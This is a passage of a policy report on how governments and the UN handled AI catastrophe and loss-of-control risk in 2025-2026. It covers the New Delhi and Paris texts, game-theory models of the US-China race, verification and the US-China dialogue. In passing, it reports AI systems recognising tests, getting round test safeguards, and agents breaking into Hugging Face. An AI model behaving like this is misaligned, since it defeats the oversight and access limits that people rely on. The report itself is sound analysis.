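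Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect organisations to extend trust gradually. Their argument and Vedyakhin's plan share a weakness, because some AI systems can now recognise when they are being tested.

### What Russian diplomats say about control

Russia's public position has moved a little since 2023, when its delegate told the UN Security Council that the link between AI and threats to peace was somewhat artificial. When the Council discussed AI again on 23 September 2026, Russia's deputy ambassador said that reducing AI's risks meant, first of all, ensuring human control over what it does, according to Xinhua.

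He added that each state should decide on such controls for itself, and that any talks should be between governments and based on consensus. On those terms, no foreign inspector could enter a Russian laboratory, and Russia could block any agreement it disliked. According to RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, the Russian mission also argued that Western countries dominated the Council and would use it to impose a self-interested approach and strengthen their lead in AI. So Russia now accepts human control in principle but opposes letting anyone else check that it is applied.

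No Russian scientist seems to have become well known for warning about extinction, unlike Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng in China. But few Western organisers now invite Russians, and a warning in Russian might not have reached readers abroad.

Russia has usually taken part when organisers have let it. It endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026 and voted for the United Nations' scientific panel on AI that month, and Putin was at the Shenzhen summit in November. Its absence from texts that Western governments organised is therefore weak evidence of what its leaders fear.

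Sanctions have probably affected Russia's position more than missed summits have. Vedyakhin put Russia six to nine months behind the United States and China, and expected the gap in computing power to grow because sanctions limit access to technology. This gives Russia mixed motives about slowing AI development. It could catch up if only the United States and China slowed down, but a limit on every country might keep it behind permanently.

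### New Delhi: a declaration everyone could endorse

India hosted the fourth AI summit in the series in February 2026. The New Delhi Declaration is organised around seven themes, which the hosts called *chakras*:

- access to computing and other AI resources
- economic growth and social good
- secure and trusted AI
- AI for science
- social empowerment
- skills and jobs
- energy and efficiency

None of the seven is about catastrophic harm, loss of control or biological weapons. The closest is the one on security and trust, in which the endorsers stress technical robustness, acknowledge industry's voluntary measures, and note plans for a shared collection of testing tools and good practices.

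The companies' promises also changed. At Seoul in 2024, developers made commitments on safety. In New Delhi, one of their two voluntary commitments was to help produce evidence about AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good'*.

The United States, China, Britain and Russia all endorsed the declaration, although the United States and Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier.

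The American government still opposed international rules on AI. The day before the declaration was adopted, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said at the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that he was speaking at a session on American AI exports. The declaration creates no authority over anyone, and a government that wants to sell its country's AI abroad has little reason to oppose wider access to it.

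China had been asking for wider access since 2023. The New Delhi declaration also mentions open-source applications (CADE, *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, 2026), and China is a leading producer of open models.

Britain's decision to sign is harder to explain, because it had found the Paris text too weak on national security and the New Delhi text is hardly stronger. It probably signed because the text committed it to so little and refusing would have annoyed India.

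About three times as many governments and organisations endorsed the New Delhi Declaration as had backed the Bletchley Declaration. The hosts reached that number with a text that governments could accept whether or not they feared extinction from AI.

### 88 or 91 endorsers

Many reports said 88 countries had endorsed the declaration. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, explained that the 88 were 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The two organisations were the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

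The Indian government announced in Digital India's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) that more countries had joined after the summit, which raised the total to 91. CADE's figure of 91 also includes both countries and organisations. If no further organisation joined, 89 of the 91 are countries.

### Is extinction a rich countries' worry?

The subjects chosen for New Delhi fit a common objection to the extinction statement, that only people in rich countries are in a position to worry about the end of humanity. Officials from poorer countries seldom say this so bluntly, and more often talk about other problems without mentioning extinction.

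Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the United Nations, co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026), she says some countries have strong infrastructure and research while others still struggle with internet connections. Vaishnaw summed up India's goal as making AI "reach everyone in society", according to Millennium Post's *AI for All*.

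Iraq's delegate made a similar case in August 2025 on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, he wanted fair access, help building skills and institutions, and a full role for developing countries in deciding the rules.

Governments have good reasons for these priorities. Most leading developers are in the United States and China, so the government of El Salvador can do little about what they build, but it can improve its own schools and networks. Rules against distant dangers might also make AI more expensive or harder to obtain. And some harms are already present. Models work worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to a brief from the UN's scientific panel.

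But a danger can still harm countries that have little influence over it. An engineered virus or an AI system that had escaped control would not stay in the country that produced it, and poor countries would have fewer defences. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six.

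Opinions also do not divide neatly by region. Dylan Baker, who works at an American research institute, made nearly the same objection in 2023, and young Indians in GlobeScan's survey were as worried about AI in general as young Americans.

### Replies from Kenya, Barbados and elsewhere

Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, and fifteen others signed a declaration in March 2026 that addresses both present harms and possible catastrophes. The text is in The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026). The other signers from outside the West were the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, Yi Zeng, and former presidents Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Elbegdorj Tsakhia of Mongolia. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed.

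They warned that the biological, chemical and nuclear risks of military AI "could be catastrophic". They also objected to surveillance, discrimination and misinformation, and to data centres that use up scarce water, often at the expense of the most vulnerable people. They called AI a shared global challenge, "not a race between a handful of countries or companies".

They answer the objection by arguing that a government doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of danger, because both come from companies that nobody adequately regulates. This is a sensible basis for a coalition, but the signers avoided the word "extinction", did not mention loss of control, and asked for a broader idea of AI safety that would include AI's social, political and economic effects. Someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy could sign it as easily as Bengio could. Thigo's signature shows that a Kenyan official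 takes catastrophic misuse seriously, but not that he expects AI to end humanity.

Barbados and the United Nations held a summit on AI safety in November 2026. According to Xinhua, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said there that safety and access were inseparable, because a country that can't understand and regulate AI systems can't protect its people from them.

She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. In allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), she says this should be "a condition of the sale". The switch would let Barbados stop using a dangerous model but would not stop the model from running elsewhere.

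### A vote on forty names

The UN General Assembly set up its panel of 40 experts and the Global Dialogue for governments in August 2025 without a vote. Neither can make rules.

The United States let that resolution pass but objected when the Assembly moved to appoint the panel's members on 12 February 2026. It asked for a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2; only Paraguay voted with it. China and Russia voted in favour. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 of the 193 member states did not vote.

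The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a "significant overreach" and said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". According to AP (2026), she also said that the United States would not give up authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Nine days later, India announced that the United States had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The United States evidently found international principles easier to accept than even a weak international institution.

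China's vote was in line with what it had long wanted from the United Nations. Its delegate asked the panel to treat helping countries build their own capacity as a "core issue", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Russia's candidate, Andrey Neznamov, who chairs the commission on the Russian ethics code, won a seat. Ukraine abstained because of him, citing his links to Russian state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

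Governments were approving a list of names, not voting on whether AI might kill everyone. Many of the delegates who spoke were most interested in fairness between countries.

The July dialogue in Geneva at least brought more countries into the discussion. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that 111 of the countries attending had never taken part in any discussion on AI before.

### Loss of control returns to government texts

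In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Norway and Finland asked other governments to sign *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Frontier models are the most capable ones at any given time. The signers of the 21 September text noted that AI systems had recently got round test safeguards and broken into real-world systems, and wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" (President of Finland, 2026).

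They asked for mandatory testing by independent evaluators before release, and for shared reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to consider creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI became dangerously capable. The IDAIS scientists had proposed something similar in Venice two years earlier.

The first list of signatories included leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission. Among them were William Ruto of Kenya, Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan and Lawrence Wong of Singapore. No Latin American leader was on that list. By 20 November, 32 states had signed. Ruto's and Ramaphosa's signatures are better evidence than Thigo's against the claim that only Western governments worry about control, because Ruto and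 Ramaphosa head their governments. But in the text they signed, they warned of "serious risks", not extinction, and promised not to widen the gap in access.

France went further on 9 November with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Nearly two years earlier, it had hosted the Paris summit whose statement left out catastrophic danger. In the new text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), governments and companies agreed to work on a common way of evaluating the risks of frontier models. They listed dangerous misuse and the risks of growing autonomy and misalignment, "including loss of control".

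The companies promised to have ways to shut down models they operate themselves, including during training. They also promised to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves much of the decision to them. The agreement contains no shared limits on risk. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the French group CeSIA complained that the agreement was too weak.

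France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed on the day, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The call stayed open to new signers. The Dutch government's list of 10 November also included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and two weeks later President Emmanuel Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. He argued that companies should have to accept the principles to gain access to markets. The Beijing IDAIS statement had made a similar proposal for countries in 2024.

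China, Google and Meta did not sign. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, joined the meeting, but the United States did not sign either.

| Text or decision in 2026 | United States | China | Russia | What it contains on catastrophe or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the UN panel's members, February | Against | For | For | Nothing |
| New Delhi Declaration, February | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | No mention of catastrophe or loss of control |
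| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | Not on first list | Not on first list | Not on first list | Human control; tests before release; a possible international institution |
| Paris Call, November | Joined the meeting, did not sign | Did not sign | Not on the list of 10 November | Loss of control; dangerous misuse |

The only text that the United States, China and Russia all endorsed left out the danger. None of the three was among the first signers of the two texts that dealt with control, and neither was India, which had hosted the New Delhi summit. Chinese and Russian diplomats have both called for control, so the missing signatures don't necessarily mean that these governments don't care about it. American officials object to the proposed remedy. At the Security Council on 23 September, after Bengio had warned of catastrophic misuse and loss of control, Kratsios said that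 rapid progress in AI was no reason to press a pause button.

### Guterres asks for a framework within a year

Guterres has gone further than most governments. On 16 September 2026, he listed "runaway artificial intelligence", the climate crisis and deepening inequality as three existential threats to the world, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He was evidently using "existential" loosely, since inequality would not cause human extinction, but he did put AI that escapes control in the same class as climate change.

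On 23 November, at the end of the summit in Barbados, he called on governments to start talks on a framework for managing AI's risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted them to develop it within a year, with credible and independent oversight. It would include:

- common safety measures and approaches to testing
- basic requirements for transparency
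- independent evaluation of advanced models
- help for countries that can't yet do these things themselves

Gill had described the proposal three days earlier as "not a treaty" and "not regulation", but something countries could use to build their own safety systems. That makes it easier to accept, and the United States might not accept it in any other form. It also means a government could adopt the framework and still let its companies build whatever they liked. Independent oversight would be the most demanding part, and Russia and the United States have both insisted that national governments make such decisions.

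The summit's participants called for more investment in AI in developing countries and proposed regional pools of computer chips so that every country could have some computing power. Mottley said they had also urged support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control. The summit was never meant to produce a negotiated agreement.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

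## 2025 to 2026: how rivalry affects the chance of agreement

The United States and China could both fear a catastrophe from AI and still race towards it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why.

### A game with invented numbers

Suppose two rival states must each decide whether to hold back on the most dangerous kinds of AI or to race. The numbers in this example are invented. Each state loses 100 if a catastrophe occurs. The probability of a catastrophe is 2% if both hold back, 10% if one races and 15% if both race. A state that races alone gains 5 from its lead, and the state left behind loses 6. If both race, neither gets ahead.

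A state's expected result is the probability of catastrophe times −100, plus the gain or minus the loss. The last column repeats the calculation for a calmer state, which thinks each probability is a fifth as large.

| Outcome | Worried state | Calmer state |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | −2 | −0.4 |
| It races alone | −10 + 5 = −5 | −2 + 5 = +3 |
| It is left behind | −10 − 6 = −16 | −2 − 6 = −8 |
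| Both race | −15 | −3 |

A worried state that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, since −2 is better than −5. If it expects the rival to race, it should race, since −15 is slightly better than −16. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Each will hunt a hare alone if they doubt the other will turn up.

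A calmer state should race whatever its rival does. If the rival doesn't race, racing gives the state +3 instead of −0.4, and if the rival does, racing gives it −3 instead of −8. Two calmer states are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, where both race and end up with −3 each, although both would have preferred the −0.4 they would get if neither raced.

If only one state is worried, the other races. The worried state then gets a payoff of −16 if it holds back and −15 if it races, so it races too, just as it would if it were not worried.

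Two worried states will also race if each underestimates the other's concern. Even if Beijing knows that Washington is worried, it should expect Washington to race if Washington thinks Beijing is not worried. To avoid a race in this model, both states must be worried and know that the other is too. They also need some trust, because a stag hunt can still end in a race that neither side wants.

How much a state needs to trust its rival depends on how bad it would be to lose. With these numbers, a worried state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that its rival will too. If the harm from being left behind were 20 instead of 6, that chance would have to be more than 83%. A government that regards its rival's lead as a disaster therefore needs much more reassurance before holding back, even if its fear of AI is unchanged.

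An extremely fearful state would hold back even without trusting its rival. If the probabilities doubled to 4%, 20% and 30%, a worried state would do better to hold back even if its rival raced, scoring −26 rather than −30.

### What published models add

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, finds the same two games. In its model, A is the value of developing AGI first, B is the value of coming second, x is the chance that a careful country comes first against one that accelerates, and c is the damage both countries should expect if either accelerates. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game like the stag hunt if it is smaller. The model assumes that both governments judge the risk alike, so it does not cover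 cases where one is more worried than the other.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for losing control to be worse than winning is good. They assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner got there by racing. For two evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt that superintelligence is possible, their formulas imply that both race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those two values, the result depends on whether the rivals trust each other.

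Two of the seven researchers work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Anyone can check the researchers' formulas, but their claim that governments are moving towards the conditions for a pause is less well supported. Their evidence is American polls, the extinction statement and the Bletchley Declaration, none of which shows how harmful the Chinese leadership thinks losing control of AI would be.

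*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the discussion forum LessWrong, offers a simpler calculation. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of it is enough to turn the race into a stag hunt. If it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. This usefully corrects the view that only near-certain doom could make restraint rational, but it doesn't show what ratio a president or a general secretary has in mind.

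The result also depends on whether a second racer adds to the danger. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) analyses a race to build self-improving AI. If each side's project brings a separate risk, a large enough risk makes it foolish to start one. But if either every such project ends in disaster or none does, a second project adds no danger, and a state that expects its rival to go ahead has little reason to abstain.

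Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other might as well too, since a flammable house will burn down anyway. The neighbours would be unlikely to start out this way, but Conitzer thinks they would fall into it by habit, after years of lighting tiny candles, when the shops suddenly had only very large ones. AI developers have likewise grown used to pushing ahead with weaker systems.

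### What the game leaves out

The invented game treats each state as a single player, but companies build most advanced AI, and they compete with rivals at home and abroad. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that care only about profit, which a disaster would end for both. When the risk is low, the companies race. When it is medium, they may race or keep to a safe pace, and when it is high, they keep to the safe pace. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

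They also find that restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their strongest systems for a while, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is a realistic worry because AI companies often use models internally before releasing them.

If a third country could build equally dangerous AI, two rivals who held back would still be exposed to its mistakes. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a pause harder to achieve, though they think few countries have enough computing power and talent to matter now.

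Nobody knows the real probabilities, and people who are worried may be worried about different things. In October 2026 Conitzer attended an event run by the non-profit FAR.AI, where a working group listed the conditions under which self-improving AI would be acceptable. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure that an AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that the participants had different scenarios in mind. Two governments will find it even harder than safety specialists in one room to establish that they share a concern.

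Finally, governments make these choices repeatedly, which can help them cooperate. Abraham and colleagues explain that players can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma if they value the future enough and don't know when the game will end. Each holds back because cheating would set off a race later. But this threat works only if cheating is visible, and whoever develops AGI first may end the game.

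Repeated rounds can also hide the danger of unsafe development. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a race in which unsafe development earns more in every round, and two unsafe players earn more per round than two safe ones, but the risk of disaster accumulates. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. The safe pair therefore scores higher on average once the accumulated risk passes about 13%, but a player who looks only at the next round would never see a reason to develop safely.

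### The language of winning

The Trump administration published its main AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. Its foreword quotes the president calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Its opening lines, which Asia Times reproduces, compare the AI contest with the space race and call it imperative to win. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, also said he wanted the United States to win, according to AFP's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance* (2025).

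The diplomatic aims in the third part of *America's AI Action Plan* include exporting American AI to allies, countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, and preventing adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* contrasts the plan with China's from the same month and finds the American tone somewhat antagonistic even towards partners.

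In terms of the game, this language makes winning sound more valuable and losing sound worse. It doesn't show that the administration meant to build superintelligence first whatever the risk. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) distinguish a race to superintelligence from the wish to keep a general lead in technology, which they considered dominant in American politics. A country can try to sell more chips and software than its rival without taking unusual risks. But a reader in Beijing can't easily tell which of the two the US government is pursuing.

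The plan also no longer fully describes American policy. In June 2026 the administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security, which cover cyberattacks and the malicious use of advanced AI.

### "They would not stop"

The most common American argument against a pause is that China would carry on. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, made this argument after the 2025 statement against superintelligence. According to Roussel and colleagues, he pointed to Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, who had announced a plan to develop superintelligence and invest more than $53 billion. He argued that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

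In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that hopes for an international treaty on safety seemed "fanciful" to him, as quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Even some people who want a slowdown worry about China taking the lead. In a September 2026 essay calling for a slowdown, Dario Amodei warned that a Chinese lead would be very dangerous, and not only for Americans, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

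The Chinese version of this argument is that the United States would not stop either, and that its proposals are meant to keep China behind. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told Lim and Kok that China sees a "zero sum" attitude in Washington as the main problem. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a centre for international security at Tsinghua University, complains in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the United States wants to discuss shared risks while expanding sanctions and export controls. She also criticises Beijing, which she says has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the talks.

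Both arguments are reasonable objections to stopping alone, because in a stag hunt a state that holds back while its rival races gets the worst result. But neither shows that a joint pause would fail, since in a stag hunt a state will stop if it expects the other to. The claim that China would race *even if the United States verifiably stopped* is stronger, because it implies that Chinese leaders think the danger is small or the prize is enormous. Alibaba's plan is limited evidence for that, because it shows what one company wants to build while everyone else is building too.

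As the follower, China has an extra reason for suspicion, because a freeze would preserve the American lead. In one version of Roussel and colleagues' game, the leader is frightened enough to pause and the follower takes the chance to overtake. But the American lead is shrinking. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October 2026, compared with 15% earlier in the year. A freeze would put China at less of a disadvantage than before, but in Roussel and colleagues' game a race is most likely when the rivals are nearly level.

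### Checking what a data centre trains

Trust would matter less if each side could see what the other was doing. Satellites can find a very large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concede that many ideal technical solutions don't exist yet. They argue that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often substitute for them. Verification therefore depends largely on what governments will allow.

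Governments have good reasons to refuse an agreement. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to know that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that they learn how to attack it. In September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models by collecting their output. China called the accusation groundless. American laboratories that believe it are unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors.

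Katzke and Futerman are still optimistic. They expect a superintelligence project to need the largest data centres and to be easy to distinguish from ordinary civilian AI. They also argue that checks needn't be perfect. If both sides much prefer joint restraint to a race, each can tolerate some doubt about the other, as the 25% threshold in the invented game illustrates.

The claim about civilian AI now looks doubtful. Companies that pursue self-improving AI also sell chatbots and programming tools, so the most dangerous project and the everyday business may share chips. Katzke and Futerman note that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. Their case for tolerating doubt also depends on both governments understanding the danger, which is uncertain.

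### Chips for safety

One proposed bargain, "chips for safety", would have the United States relax its export controls on advanced AI chips in return for China's promise of stronger safety measures.

Mark Beall, an American AI policy specialist, wrote in Townhall (2026) about his meetings with Chinese Communist Party advisers, heads of AI laboratories and security strategists. They always raised their complaints in the same order, starting with export controls, and then asked to move the discussion from competition to "managed risk". Beall took this as proof that American pressure was working, but it is equally consistent with their wanting the pressure removed.

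The game gives one argument for the bargain, which is that chips can make up for a state's lack of fear. If the less worried state received chips worth 4 for holding back, it would get 3.6 when its rival also held back, compared with the 3 it could gain by racing. Its prisoner's dilemma would then become a stag hunt.

Trading chips for safety promises works only if delivery depends on conduct that the supplier can check. Chips are hard to take back after delivery, and the recipient could quietly drop its promise and use them to develop AI faster. Such a bargain would also be weak evidence of shared concern, because a government that wanted the chips would sign whether it was worried or not.

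In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) wants Washington to reject any deal that lifts export controls, as it did in 2024, when China's delegation in Geneva put the controls first. He also thinks a grand bargain to end the competition is neither realistic nor desirable. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that lifting the controls may gain Washington less than it hopes if they can't prevent China from developing advanced AI on their own.

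Meanwhile, in January 2026, Washington allowed sales to China of the H200, a powerful though not the newest Nvidia chip, in exchange for a quarter of the revenue, according to *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calls the rule "strategically incoherent" because it acknowledges serious national security risks while creating a way to sell the chips. The rule also makes it harder to negotiate a deal that trades chips for safety commitments, because Chinese officials have learned that Washington will relax the controls for money alone.

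### Why rivals can agree on narrow matters

Some dangers, such as a terrorist group using AI to make a virus, give neither Beijing nor Washington an advantage. Without the gain of 5 and the loss of 6 in the invented game, holding back is the better choice for both the calmer state and the worried one, whatever the rival does. Rivals can therefore reach agreements about such dangers without much fear or trust, so these agreements are weak evidence that they share a fear of extinction.

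Officials have started with a shared threat, non-state actors. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the planned talks would look for "best practices" to keep AI models away from them, Semafor reports. Xiao also considers misuse by such groups the most promising subject for early cooperation. She suggests that the two governments agree on types of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities.

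Accidents are another shared problem, because one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack and retaliate. Xiao proposes emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. Her colleague Sun Chenghao told Lim and Kok that an American proposal for an alert system requires only an admission that both countries are vulnerable, not "strategic mutual trust". The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 is an example of that vulnerability. According to Xiao, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the attack.

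CNAS (2026) thinks similar measures to prevent accidents with military AI are possible, and cites the 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons as a precedent. But a communication channel doesn't help if nobody answers, as happened in 1999, when US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

American specialists disagree about how closely the two governments should work together. Singer wants them to compare methods of testing models for extreme risks, including teams that try to make a model misbehave. He would not have them share the prompts that draw out sensitive data, or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment favours "AI safety in parallel", and said at Brookings in October 2026 that the best near-term result might be something "short of cooperation"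 but better than unrestrained competition. At the same event, Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed starting by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a template for now, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the necessary data.

Countries can also use talks to compete with each other. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former US export control official in Beijing, who called talks a matter of "self-preservation". She wanted to learn about China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities, and even how to exploit them. A Chinese official who read that would have a reason to send diplomats rather than engineers.

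Comparing test results might still show each side whether the other sees the same danger, which an alert system can't do. Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark of Anthropic found the results similar to his company's. This is some evidence that Chinese and American specialists recognise the same problems, and each side can now know that the other does. It doesn't give either side a reason to slow down first. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, expects little change in the competition because companies in both countries will keep pressing for an advantage.

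## May to December 2026: what the United States, China and Russia discussed and agreed

In February 2026 the United States and China both declined to sign the A Coruña declaration, a non-binding text on military AI from a summit in Spain. China had also turned down a similar text in Seoul in 2024, which the United States supported. Nine months later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries' presidents had agreed that people must take part in major military decisions, which is close to the terms of such texts. Refusing to sign in Spain therefore did not mean that the two governments would reject similar terms with each other.

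Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. To judge what they achieved, it helps to ask whether the two governments named loss of control over AI as a risk, whether they made any binding commitments, and whether either could check that the other had kept them.

### Beijing in May: an agreement to talk

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, the first visit to China by a US president since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced that the two countries would build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and that Xi would come to Washington in the autumn.

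Two days later, a reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about AI. Guo replied that the presidents had discussed it and agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo wanted the two countries to promote AI's development and improve its governance, but he didn't mention any particular danger.

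This was still a change for the Trump administration, which had shown no interest in continuing the 2024 Geneva talks. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reports that the dialogue would be the first on AI under this administration. Specialists were cautious about the new channels, and the introduction to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* refers to their "uncertain promise".

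*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended that the two governments share technical good practice, without negotiating, on cyberattacks, AI help with weapons, and reliability failures. The agenda would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. Each delegation would combine senior officials with technical experts, because the Geneva meeting had stalled without the right mix. The plan would fail the second and third tests by design. The paper argued that a modest exchange would survive, while an attempt at arms control would not.

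### September: AI joins the trade talks

The governments followed only part of that advice. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's state visit, and China's commerce ministry later announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the dialogue was part of the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations. That round also covered tariff cuts, a trade council and an investment council.

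This arrangement was practical because the trade negotiators were already meeting regularly. But it put economic officials in charge of the AI talks and made it harder to discuss AI safety separately from chips. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week. A negotiator handling tariffs, chips and AI incidents together can easily offer a concession on one in return for another.

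Bessent said that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. On 23 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council for a similar global alert system, but as the last of three steps. Countries would first make small agreements that all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify each other's commitments. The United States and China skipped those two steps and started with a two-country version of the third.

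On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic at the summit, but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He also wrote that America's guardrail was its Department of Justice. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control".

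The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a government can want human control without wanting new rules. But Xi did not confirm Trump's account of China's position, which is a reason to be cautious about later American accounts of what Xi agreed to.

### One agreement, two texts

Late on 25 September, the White House published the results of the summit in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published its own list the next day. The table compares the passages on AI. The American wording is as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording is from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

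| Point | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
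| Alerts | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No mention of such an agreement |

The passages match almost word for word apart from the name, so officials had evidently negotiated the wording. This is the best-documented result of the year because both governments published it themselves. The governments promised to talk and to set up a channel. Neither mentioned loss of control, and "risks and benefits" is broad enough to cover anything from job losses to extinction.

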